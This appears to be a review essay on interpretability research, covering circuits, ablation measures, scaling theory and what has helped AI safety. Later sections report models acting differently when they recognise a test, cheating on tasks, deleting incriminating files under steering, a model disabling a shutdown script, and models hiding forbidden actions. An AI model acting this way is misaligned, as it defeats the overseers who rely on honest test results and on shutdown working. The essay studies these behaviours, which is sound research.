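Another approach is to combine operations without finding their circuits. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) looked for algorithmic primitives, small steps such as computing a distance or checking an answer. They grouped similar patterns of activity in Microsoft's Phi-4 as it wrote out solutions to problems, and labelled the groups from the surrounding text. They then made a vector for each group by adapting Todd and colleagues' function-vector method.

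One of the problems was to find the shortest route through several cities. A common shortcut is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. Adding the vector for this step increased the proportion of routes that used the shortcut by up to 56%. The effect was not very specific, since adding the vector for giving a final answer also increased that proportion by up to 23%. Some vectors from mathematics competition problems had a similar effect on the routes, which is evidence that the steps are not tied to one kind of problem.

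Lippl and colleagues' best test of composition combined two simple tasks: naming the last point on a path, and naming whichever point had the higher reward. The compound task was to find which of two paths' endpoints had the higher reward. Llama 3 8B could do this after seeing examples but not without them. When the researchers added the vectors for both simple tasks, the model did nearly as well without examples as with them.

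This comes close to predicting a new behaviour from known parts, but the same method failed in some of the other models tested. Like function vectors, these vectors trigger a procedure but don't show how it works.

### Two steps or a direct answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". As in Gemma 2, the attribution graph has both a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. On the path through Texas, the Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

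The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them, which makes the tests more convincing. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The researchers then found features for California in the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland. When they activated these in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

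The swap shows that a part found on one prompt can play the same role on another. But the two prompts differ by only one word, and the researchers had to make a graph for each. They got satisfying insight from such graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Other questions with the same two-step form may not involve two steps inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested this mainly in Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, although the model could answer each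 step separately.

A second decoding method and interventions on the model's activity gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the intermediate answer was present in a form the logit lens cannot read. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a way to predict which route a model takes. For each task, they tested how well one fixed shift could turn the vectors for the inputs into those for the final answers. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate step tended to be. How well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the variation in that trace among 12 tasks.

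Within a single task, some examples had a clear intermediate step and others had none. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods return one circuit per task without checking whether the model processes all the examples the same way. These methods would therefore miss such a difference.

A model can also have both parts and fail to combine them. Llama 3 3B got 20–100% of the two-step questions wrong, depending on the task, even when it could answer both steps. On four selected tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, still failed on 18%.

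### What the known heads leave out

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied three tasks that seem well suited to a shared explanation: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In a typical prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and GPT-2 Small has to give the month for a fourth. The circuits for the three tasks shared several important heads. The table shows how much performance fell when each of these heads was removed from the circuit.

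| Head | Role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Detects neighbouring items in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | Brings recent items to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The head in layer 9 is a successor head, so a researcher who knew about such heads would expect it to turn "April" into "May". Yet removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered performance by more than 90%. In the logit lens, the right answer usually appeared only after that block. Lan and colleagues conclude that the block is mainly responsible for finding the next item, and that the successor head may only strengthen the result or serve as a backup. The head's output feeds into the block, so the two could also find the next item together.

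Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama 2 7B, where the tasks also needed most of the 32 MLP blocks. Removing the heads in the sequence circuits made the model fail on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, whereas removing random heads made it fail on 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks share circuits, but Li and Subramani raise the same objection as for the name and colour tasks. Heads that locate numbers, for instance, would matter for both adding and counting even if the model does the two in different ways.

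The explanation of filter heads has a similar gap. When Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the fruit query and also swapped the key vectors of the peach and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. The head therefore relies on keys that already contain what each item is, and earlier layers have to supply that information. In the Dallas example, the features that lead from the city to its state likewise stand in for computation in MLP blocks.

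Many of the features in these graphs are general and explain little about the particular answer. On addition prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that only mark the prompt as mathematical or make the next token likely to be a number. The model needs these features, but they do not determine which number it gives.

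## How much of a model's behaviour does one mechanism explain?

A researcher can explain one part of a model almost completely and still account for very little of what the model does. Copy suppression explains 76.9% of what head L10H7 does to GPT-2 Small's predictions. But when McDougall and colleagues removed the head's direct contribution, the model's loss on web text rose by only 0.0102, from about 3.03. These results are compatible because the 76.9% is a share of the head's effect, not of the whole model's behaviour. The table shows five totals that researchers use to calculate such shares.

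| Share of | Calculation | Result for L10H7 |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own effect | 1 − (change in predictions when only copy suppression remains / change when the head is removed) | 76.9% |
| A task score | Head's direct contribution to the right answer's lead / the model's lead | Negative on the name task |
| The model's total loss | (loss without the head − normal loss) / normal loss | 0.34% |
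| All tokens | Tokens on which the mechanism passes a chosen test / all tokens | At least 4% |
| Training compute | 1 − (compute needed to reach the loss without the head / compute needed to reach the normal loss) | About 6.5%, on an assumed curve |

Total loss measures what the model still gets wrong, so it is an odd baseline for the head's share. An alternative is the model's improvement over guessing. GPT-2 Small chooses among 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8, and training has reduced that by about 7.8. The head's direct effect of 0.0102 is 0.13% of this improvement. The 0.0102 figure is uncertain, because a footnote by McDougall and colleagues puts the effect above 0.05, or at least 1.6% of total loss.

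The head also matters more for some predictions than the average indicates. Half of its benefit comes from 5% of predictions. In a sample of these, 80% were copy suppression, which gives the 4% in the table. If half of the 0.0102 falls on that 5%, removing the head raises their loss by about 0.10 on average and makes the right token about 10% less probable. The share of tokens attributed to a mechanism also depends on the test. For example, the figure of nearly a third for induction heads counts every token that a head could have copied.

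Researchers usually score a whole circuit by its faithfulness on a task, such as 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. That score does not depend on how often arithmetic occurs in ordinary text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similarly high score on another narrow task, choosing a pronoun for someone already mentioned. A mixture of three mechanisms matched the models' probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. These figures are not shares of behaviour explained, because even a poor match can score well above zero. On a similar scale in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study of binding, giving every answer the same probability scored 0.50.

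The answer also depends on how researchers measure a change in predictions. In a blog post about their work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing point out that KL divergence, the measure behind the 76.9%, mostly reflects tokens that were already probable. Suppose removing a head halves the probability of a token from 0.1% to 0.05%. If that token comes next, the loss is 0.69 higher, but the KL divergence may be only about 0.0002.

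### Baselines and training compute

Researchers often test an explanation by substituting it for part of the model and measuring how much of the loss they recover:

loss recovered = (loss with the part zeroed − loss with the substitute) / (loss with the part zeroed − normal loss)

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the residual stream at one late layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The reconstruction scored 98.2% by this formula. Gao and colleagues argue that the figure is misleading, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor substitute scores well.

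"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposed a different measure. It replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as this altered GPT-4. The estimate was 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4 itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Say the normal loss is 2.00, the substitute gives 2.24 and zeroing gives 15.3. Loss recovered is then 13.06/13.3, or 98.2%. If the baseline is a model that knows only how common each word is, with a loss of 7, the share falls to 95%. With a small but competent model as the baseline, at 2.5, it is 52%. To convert loss into compute, suppose that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05:

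share of compute = (normal loss / loss with the substitute)^20

This gives (2.00/2.24)^20, or about 10%.

On the same curve, L10H7's 0.34% of the loss is equivalent to about 6.5% of the training compute, though GPT-2 Small may not follow that curve. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested how many neurons a Qwen model needs and found a 2.9% rise in loss, which would be equivalent to losing more than 40% of the training compute. Small reductions in loss take a lot of training compute, so this measure is useful for correcting the impression from loss recovered that such differences are minor.

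Gao and colleagues replaced activity at a single layer and let the rest of GPT-4 run normally, so their result still doesn't measure how well the model is understood. The features also need to be explained, and the explanations can be too broad. In an example they cite, a feature responded to "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" received a high score.

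The choice of baseline also affects the share attributed to single neurons. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, they attribute 53–57% of the right answer's lead to one or two neurons. They measured this by giving those neurons the activity they would have on the opposite kind of statement, which reverses their signal instead of removing it. Reversing every signal in the model would turn the lead into an equally large deficit, a change of 200% by the same calculation. The neurons' share of that total is therefore 26–28%, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

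Ahmad and colleagues treat ablation methods as different doses of the same intervention. A dose of +1 preserves a neuron's signal distinguishing true from false statements, 0 removes that signal, and −1 reverses it. Zeroing a neuron or setting it to its average can amount to any dose on this scale, depending on the data, so two researchers who "remove" the same neuron may remove different amounts of its signal.

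### Why shares do not add up

Even with one denominator and one baseline, the shares for separate parts need not add up to 100%. Suppose two heads can each give the right answer a lead of 3, and either takes over fully if the other is missing. Removing one costs nothing, while removing both costs 3. If researchers test the heads separately, both look worthless. If one head instead needs the other's output, removing either costs 3, and the separate effects add up to 200% of the lead. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the mismatch as an interaction:

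interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The interaction is 3 for the redundant heads and −3 for the dependent ones.

The name circuit in GPT-2 Small behaves partly like the redundant pair. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the correct name led by 2.57. Removing the three main name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them and their eight backups reduced it by 1.30, or 51%, although the reductions from removing each head separately add up to only 0.67.

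*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of self-repair between whole attention layers. It happened even in models trained without dropout, so self-repair can develop without randomly disabling parts of the model during training.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in every test of single heads in the intact model. They therefore remove the name movers first and rank the other heads by how much their ablation effects grow. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But researchers must already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

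Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of self-repair. They argue that many parts that seem to step in were already opposing the removed signal, so their opposition simply fades when the signal does. Within the normal range of activity, they describe a later part's contribution by a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

A negative slope means the part opposes the signal. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the name task, seven of ten heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. This resembles copy suppression, and it makes "share explained" ambiguous in another way. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's lead and a later part always subtracts a third of that, the lead is 2. The head's direct contribution is then 150% of the lead, but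 removing the head reduces the lead by 100%.

The effect of removing a larger group of heads can also differ from the summed effects of removing each head separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a group of 30 heads that includes five induction heads and a previous-token head. Removing all 30 together damaged induction far more than the separate removals did in total.

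Counting changed answers can also miss a head's contribution, because an answer changes only when another overtakes it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models shown images that contradict what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads that promote the remembered answer changed many answers. For 85.5% of these, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer, although single removals did weaken the remembered answer. In PaliGemma 3B, no single removal was enough for 35.3% of the changed answers, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

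Removing two components together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, removing two heads together caused a disruption of 0.004, while their separate effects added up to 0.019. At least one of the heads must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more by itself, so removing the other as well undid some of the damage. The two heads therefore probably push in opposite directions. The paper calls heads with this pattern redundant, but redundancy should make the joint effect larger than the sum.

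### Matching predictions with word counts

Some researchers have tried to account for a model's predictions as a whole instead of adding up its parts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how many predictions simple counts from the training text could reproduce. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. For each of the last seven tokens before the prediction, a rule either requires that token, ignores it or allows any token in its place. The rule then predicts:

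probability of token t = how often t follows the pattern in the training text / how often the pattern occurs

In one children's story, the text so far ended with "Roxy loved to". The rule's pattern was a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb".

For every prediction, Nguyen chose from 378 such rules the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the chosen rule's top prediction matched the model's 78% of the time, or 79% with another measure of closeness. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

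| Longest context, in tokens | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each prediction | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| One rule fixed in advance | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training text. Its 56.7% is the safer estimate of what counts from the training text can predict, because the higher figure requires choosing a rule after seeing the model's answer. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. The descriptions are also long, because each rule relies on a huge table of counts.

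*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) continued this work by testing how well simple heuristics describe models throughout training. It used 1,314 snapshots from three architectures, two of which, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. Consistent behaviour across these architectures makes the description more general. It also means that the description cannot identify the mechanism, because a model without attention heads cannot be using induction heads.

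### How much the first hundred mechanisms would cover

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that implies an answer for whole models. They suppose that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. The chance that a prediction needs the k-th most common quantum follows a power law:

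p(k) = k^−(α + 1) / the sum of j^−(α + 1) over all quanta j

Learning more quanta then lowers the loss along a power law with exponent α, which would explain why loss falls predictably as models grow. In Pythia models, the measured exponent was 0.083, so the frequencies should fall as k^−1.083.

To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped tokens whose gradients were similar, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate the same machinery. One group consisted of continuing number sequences, which is also what successor heads do. The sizes of the groups fell as roughly k^−1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, so it is compatible with 1.083. But the two values imply very different coverage:

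| Most common quanta | Predictions covered at 1.083 | Predictions covered at 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 21% |
| 10 | 22% | 50% |
| 100 | 35% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 83% |

These percentages include predictions that need quanta the model has not learned. If a model had learned only the first 10,000 quanta, the first 100 would cover 63% or 79% of the predictions that all 10,000 cover, depending on the exponent. Returns diminish quickly in either case. At the lower exponent, going from 100 quanta to 1,000 adds only 11 percentage points in the table.

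This supports starting with the most widely used mechanisms, but the calculation holds only if each prediction needs one quantum. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions need several quanta. If a prediction needs three independent quanta, the first 100 would supply all three only 4% or 36% of the time. Also, a quantum is a skill, which is not necessarily one mechanism because a single skill could require many neurons.

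Later researchers have mostly used the theory to study training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why architectures that can express more kinds of computation should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for training on limited text. Both assume that quanta are separate, so neither tests whether a model's skills come in such units.

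Michaud and colleagues also treated quanta as independent, while acknowledging that some might build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. If composite skills reuse the components, each component contributes to more predictions than the independence assumption implies, which would strengthen the leverage argument. Researchers would still have to explain how the model combines the components.

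## Which choice has helped safety sooner?

A mechanism that explains only a tiny share of a model's predictions can still matter for safety if that share includes the model's harmful behaviour. So far, research that began with a worrying behaviour has generally helped safety sooner than research that began with a general mechanism, but task circuits have contributed little of that help. In the most useful case, Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour in its own models, researchers changed single directions in a model's activations without tracing a circuit.

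### A failure traced to attention sinks

Some language models cannot keep repeating one word and eventually drift into unrelated text, which has sometimes included passages from their training data. Milad Nasr and colleagues reported this in 2023 but could offer only an intuitive explanation. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

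A model must detect which token is first to create a sink there. In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer attend mainly to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, and one or two neurons in an early MLP block respond to the difference. This method fails on a long run of one word. Each copy has little to attend to except other copies, so the layer processes it much like a word standing alone, and sinks form where there should be none. Yona and colleagues also prove that as the run grows, the vector for its last word converges to the vector for that word alone.

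Their repair changes one neuron and leaves the real sink in place:

neuron's activity at every position after the first = its activity at the second position

The second token is normally not a sink, so its value is safe to copy. With the repair, the average score across five benchmarks rose by 0.2 points in Llama 2 and fell by 0.3 in the first Llama and 0.7 in Mistral-7B. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, although Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks. They show examples of the repair working but don't report failure rates before and after it.

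A filter that blocks long repetitions would be simpler but incomplete, because Yona and colleagues found that false sinks can form without any exact repetition. The repair is also limited, because the responsible neurons differ between models and researchers have to find them again for each one. The first-layer method described above was specific to Llama 2. No one knows why false sinks lead models to reproduce training text.

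This is still the best safety result for the leverage argument. Researchers had studied sinks to process long texts and to explain huge activations, and their work also explained a failure that neither project was about. But Yona and colleagues started from the failure. They noticed that the repeated words attracted as much attention as a first token usually does, and then looked for the cause. Knowing about sinks shortened their search but probably would not have prompted it.

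### Familiar names and invented answers

The next case started from a specific behaviour: Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes declines a question and sometimes makes up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for declining are active by default. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress them and the model answers. For example, it says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer on the Batkin question, the model often claimed that he played chess.

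The same failure can happen without any intervention, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact it needs. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. So recognising a name and knowing the answer are partly separate inside the model, which explains some invented answers but not all.

Lindsey and colleagues switched refusals on and off in experiments, but did not turn the finding into a repair for the released model. Changing how often a model refuses also does not require knowing the circuit. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) discuss related work by their team at Google DeepMind, which used a sparse autoencoder to find features for entities that a model does or does not know about. They point out that many methods can find a direction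 that disrupts "I don't know" answers. They found this one interesting because it came from a search that made no reference to refusals. They also value the work more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what it revealed about invented answers.

Researchers found the circuit by studying a narrow kind of mistake, but it could affect any question about a named person or thing. This makes it close to a general mechanism.

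### Representations of being tested

Developers check for misaligned behaviour by putting a model in invented scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model recognises the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took no misaligned actions in 100 such scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it was probably being tested.

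To find out whether one caused the other, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activity that represent being tested. Some were sparse autoencoder features. Others came from pairs of sentences. For example, one sentence described the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation. Subtracting the model's activity on the second from its activity on the first gives a direction, which the researchers then weakened while the model worked through the scenarios:

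steered activity = normal activity − strength × direction

This is called steering. Every direction they tried made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, though the effect depended heavily on the kind of scenario:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
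| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the general scenarios, so the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the general scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, but much of its improvement over the older model seems real.

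Anthropic could not rule out that some of the directions also carried information about ethics. If they did, weakening them would make the model behave worse because it lost that information, rather than because it failed to recognise a test. The researchers also chose the steering strengths by trial and error. In unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model, the features predicted only weakly whether it would misbehave. Anthropic also did not know how recognising a test changes the model's actions. The change need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might make ethical principles more prominent.

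Only the assessment of the model changed. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended that audits of a model's internals become standard before release.

Later audits used better-suited tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the outputs of earlier tools, including attribution graphs, need interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so they checked their findings with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

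By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring whole audits this way. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model decided whether recognising a test had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that these figures do not show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had measured both. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

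### Whether a simple prompt would do

Researchers can measure such an effect faster and without access to a model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which Claude models tended to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. Cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, but it covers a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

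The prompt test shows how a model behaves when it is told about a test, but it cannot make a suspicious model stop suspecting one, which was the problem with Sonnet 4.5. A perfectly realistic scenario could, but Nanda and colleagues note that the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing scenarios. They could not think of a method they expected to work better than steering. Interpretability therefore added something that simpler methods could not easily replace. The simplest interpretability technique was enough, though. Directions from pairs of sentences worked at least as well as sparse autoencoder features, which had taken far more effort to develop.

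### The pragmatic position

Nanda and colleagues treat the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a model for the field. Their team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but switched to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They argue that a project should have a "North Star", a real problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to find out how a model behaves when it does not recognize that it is being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that recognition in existing test scenarios and measure what the model does.

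They reached this view partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed them. For much of 2024 the team judged the autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

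Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to try easy methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Searching for the circuit behind "shutdown resistance" would have been a slow way to find that the prompt was badly worded.

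Much of the research on both building blocks and task circuits fares poorly by these standards. Nanda and colleagues think that results from GPT-2 Small are too likely to be quirks of that model, and they hold projects on it to a higher standard. Two of the post's eight authors, McDougall and Conmy, have worked on GPT-2 Small themselves and explained its copy-suppression head.

The pragmatic position still allows the study of general mechanisms. A proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as the effect of an intervention. The repair of the colour task in GPT-2 Medium was a test of this kind, but it lacks a clear connection to a safety problem.

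### Objections to working from a goal

One commenter on the post argued that important discoveries cannot be planned this way. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to prove useful within ten years. The commenter saw the pivot as part of a wider retreat in AI safety, from trying to understand intelligence to making small reductions in risk.

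Other commenters replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created the risks. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to continue it. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it most. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the insights help with any task.

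The same critic worried that measurable goals displace understanding. In the critic's view, early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, but the field set that aside once researchers could improve scores with deep learning. The pragmatists partly agree. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to check whether the proxy tracks the goal, but that requires some understanding of the goal independent of the proxy. Sparse autoencoder research also went wrong by following a score, even though that score had no practical goal behind it, so a bad measure can mislead either kind of project.

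### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how these interact. The team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into words has gone better.

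Safety work also needs interpretability more than it used to. After Claude models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the models were responding to. Reading a model's written reasoning, the simple method that worked for Gemini, may also become too unreliable on newer models. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

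Anthropic already monitors models in production with tools that describe a model's activity in words, though Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team also continues basic research on general questions about how models think and generalise, but it now often studies concepts and behaviour and focuses less on the smallest parts of the network.

Nanda and colleagues say the two teams still differ in how they work. Lindsey's group usually starts with an interesting question, explores it freely with whatever tools seem promising, and uses a practical task mainly to check the result at the end. Nanda and colleagues think the group is unusually successful at this, but that most researchers need firmer limits.

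### The case for continuing basic research

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most optimistic case for basic research. If individual neurons are mostly understandable, researchers can study a network's own mechanisms directly, with AI agents running far more experiments than people could. Cammarata argues that the field gave up on this approach too early because its first test case, the image classifier InceptionV1, was misleading. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly understandable.

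This is a better reply to the claim that full understanding is hopeless than to the claim that it is slow. InceptionV1 is a small image model, and even a neuron with a clear function is one of a great many in a large language model. Cammarata gives a reason to expect basic research to take much less effort, but does not cite a safety problem that it has solved.

Basic research on neurons also continues in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds widely, researchers could use one dictionary to interpret neurons' outputs instead of a separate one for each layer. As in the leverage argument, a discovery about one neuron would then be easier to use elsewhere.

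### Motives and the next model

General mechanisms can be a poor guide to a model's motives. When steering made Sonnet 4.5 delete incriminating files, its attention sinks and induction heads presumably worked much as they did when it refused, so they cannot explain the change. This objection is strong against mechanisms that keep a model running, but weaker against general mechanisms that represent content. Binding, for example, helps a model keep track of which character believes what, and a representation of being tested can influence the model in otherwise dissimilar scenarios.

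Findings about one behaviour have the opposite weakness, because they can go out of date within a model release or two. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering, and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. When Anthropic steered a later Claude model in a similar way, the model mentioned tests less often but hardly misbehaved more. In peralice's experiment, the line about a benchmark mattered for Fable 5.2 but barely mattered for the version before it.

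Attention sinks have lasted longer. Yona and colleagues found the same broad mechanism in four models from two developers, although each model needed its own fix and designs with gated attention may largely lack it. Methods for studying specific behaviours have also carried over to other models. Anthropic reused its test-recognition directions on new models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their text descriptions on three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Nanda and colleagues think interpretability now contributes to safety mostly through such methods, because today's models differ too much from future ones for most specific findings to last.

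Those methods build partly on earlier basic research. Steering works only because models represent many concepts as directions in their activity, which researchers had studied long before they had a model that recognised when it was being tested. Work on specific behaviours helped sooner with Sonnet 4.5 partly because other researchers had already done the slower basic research.
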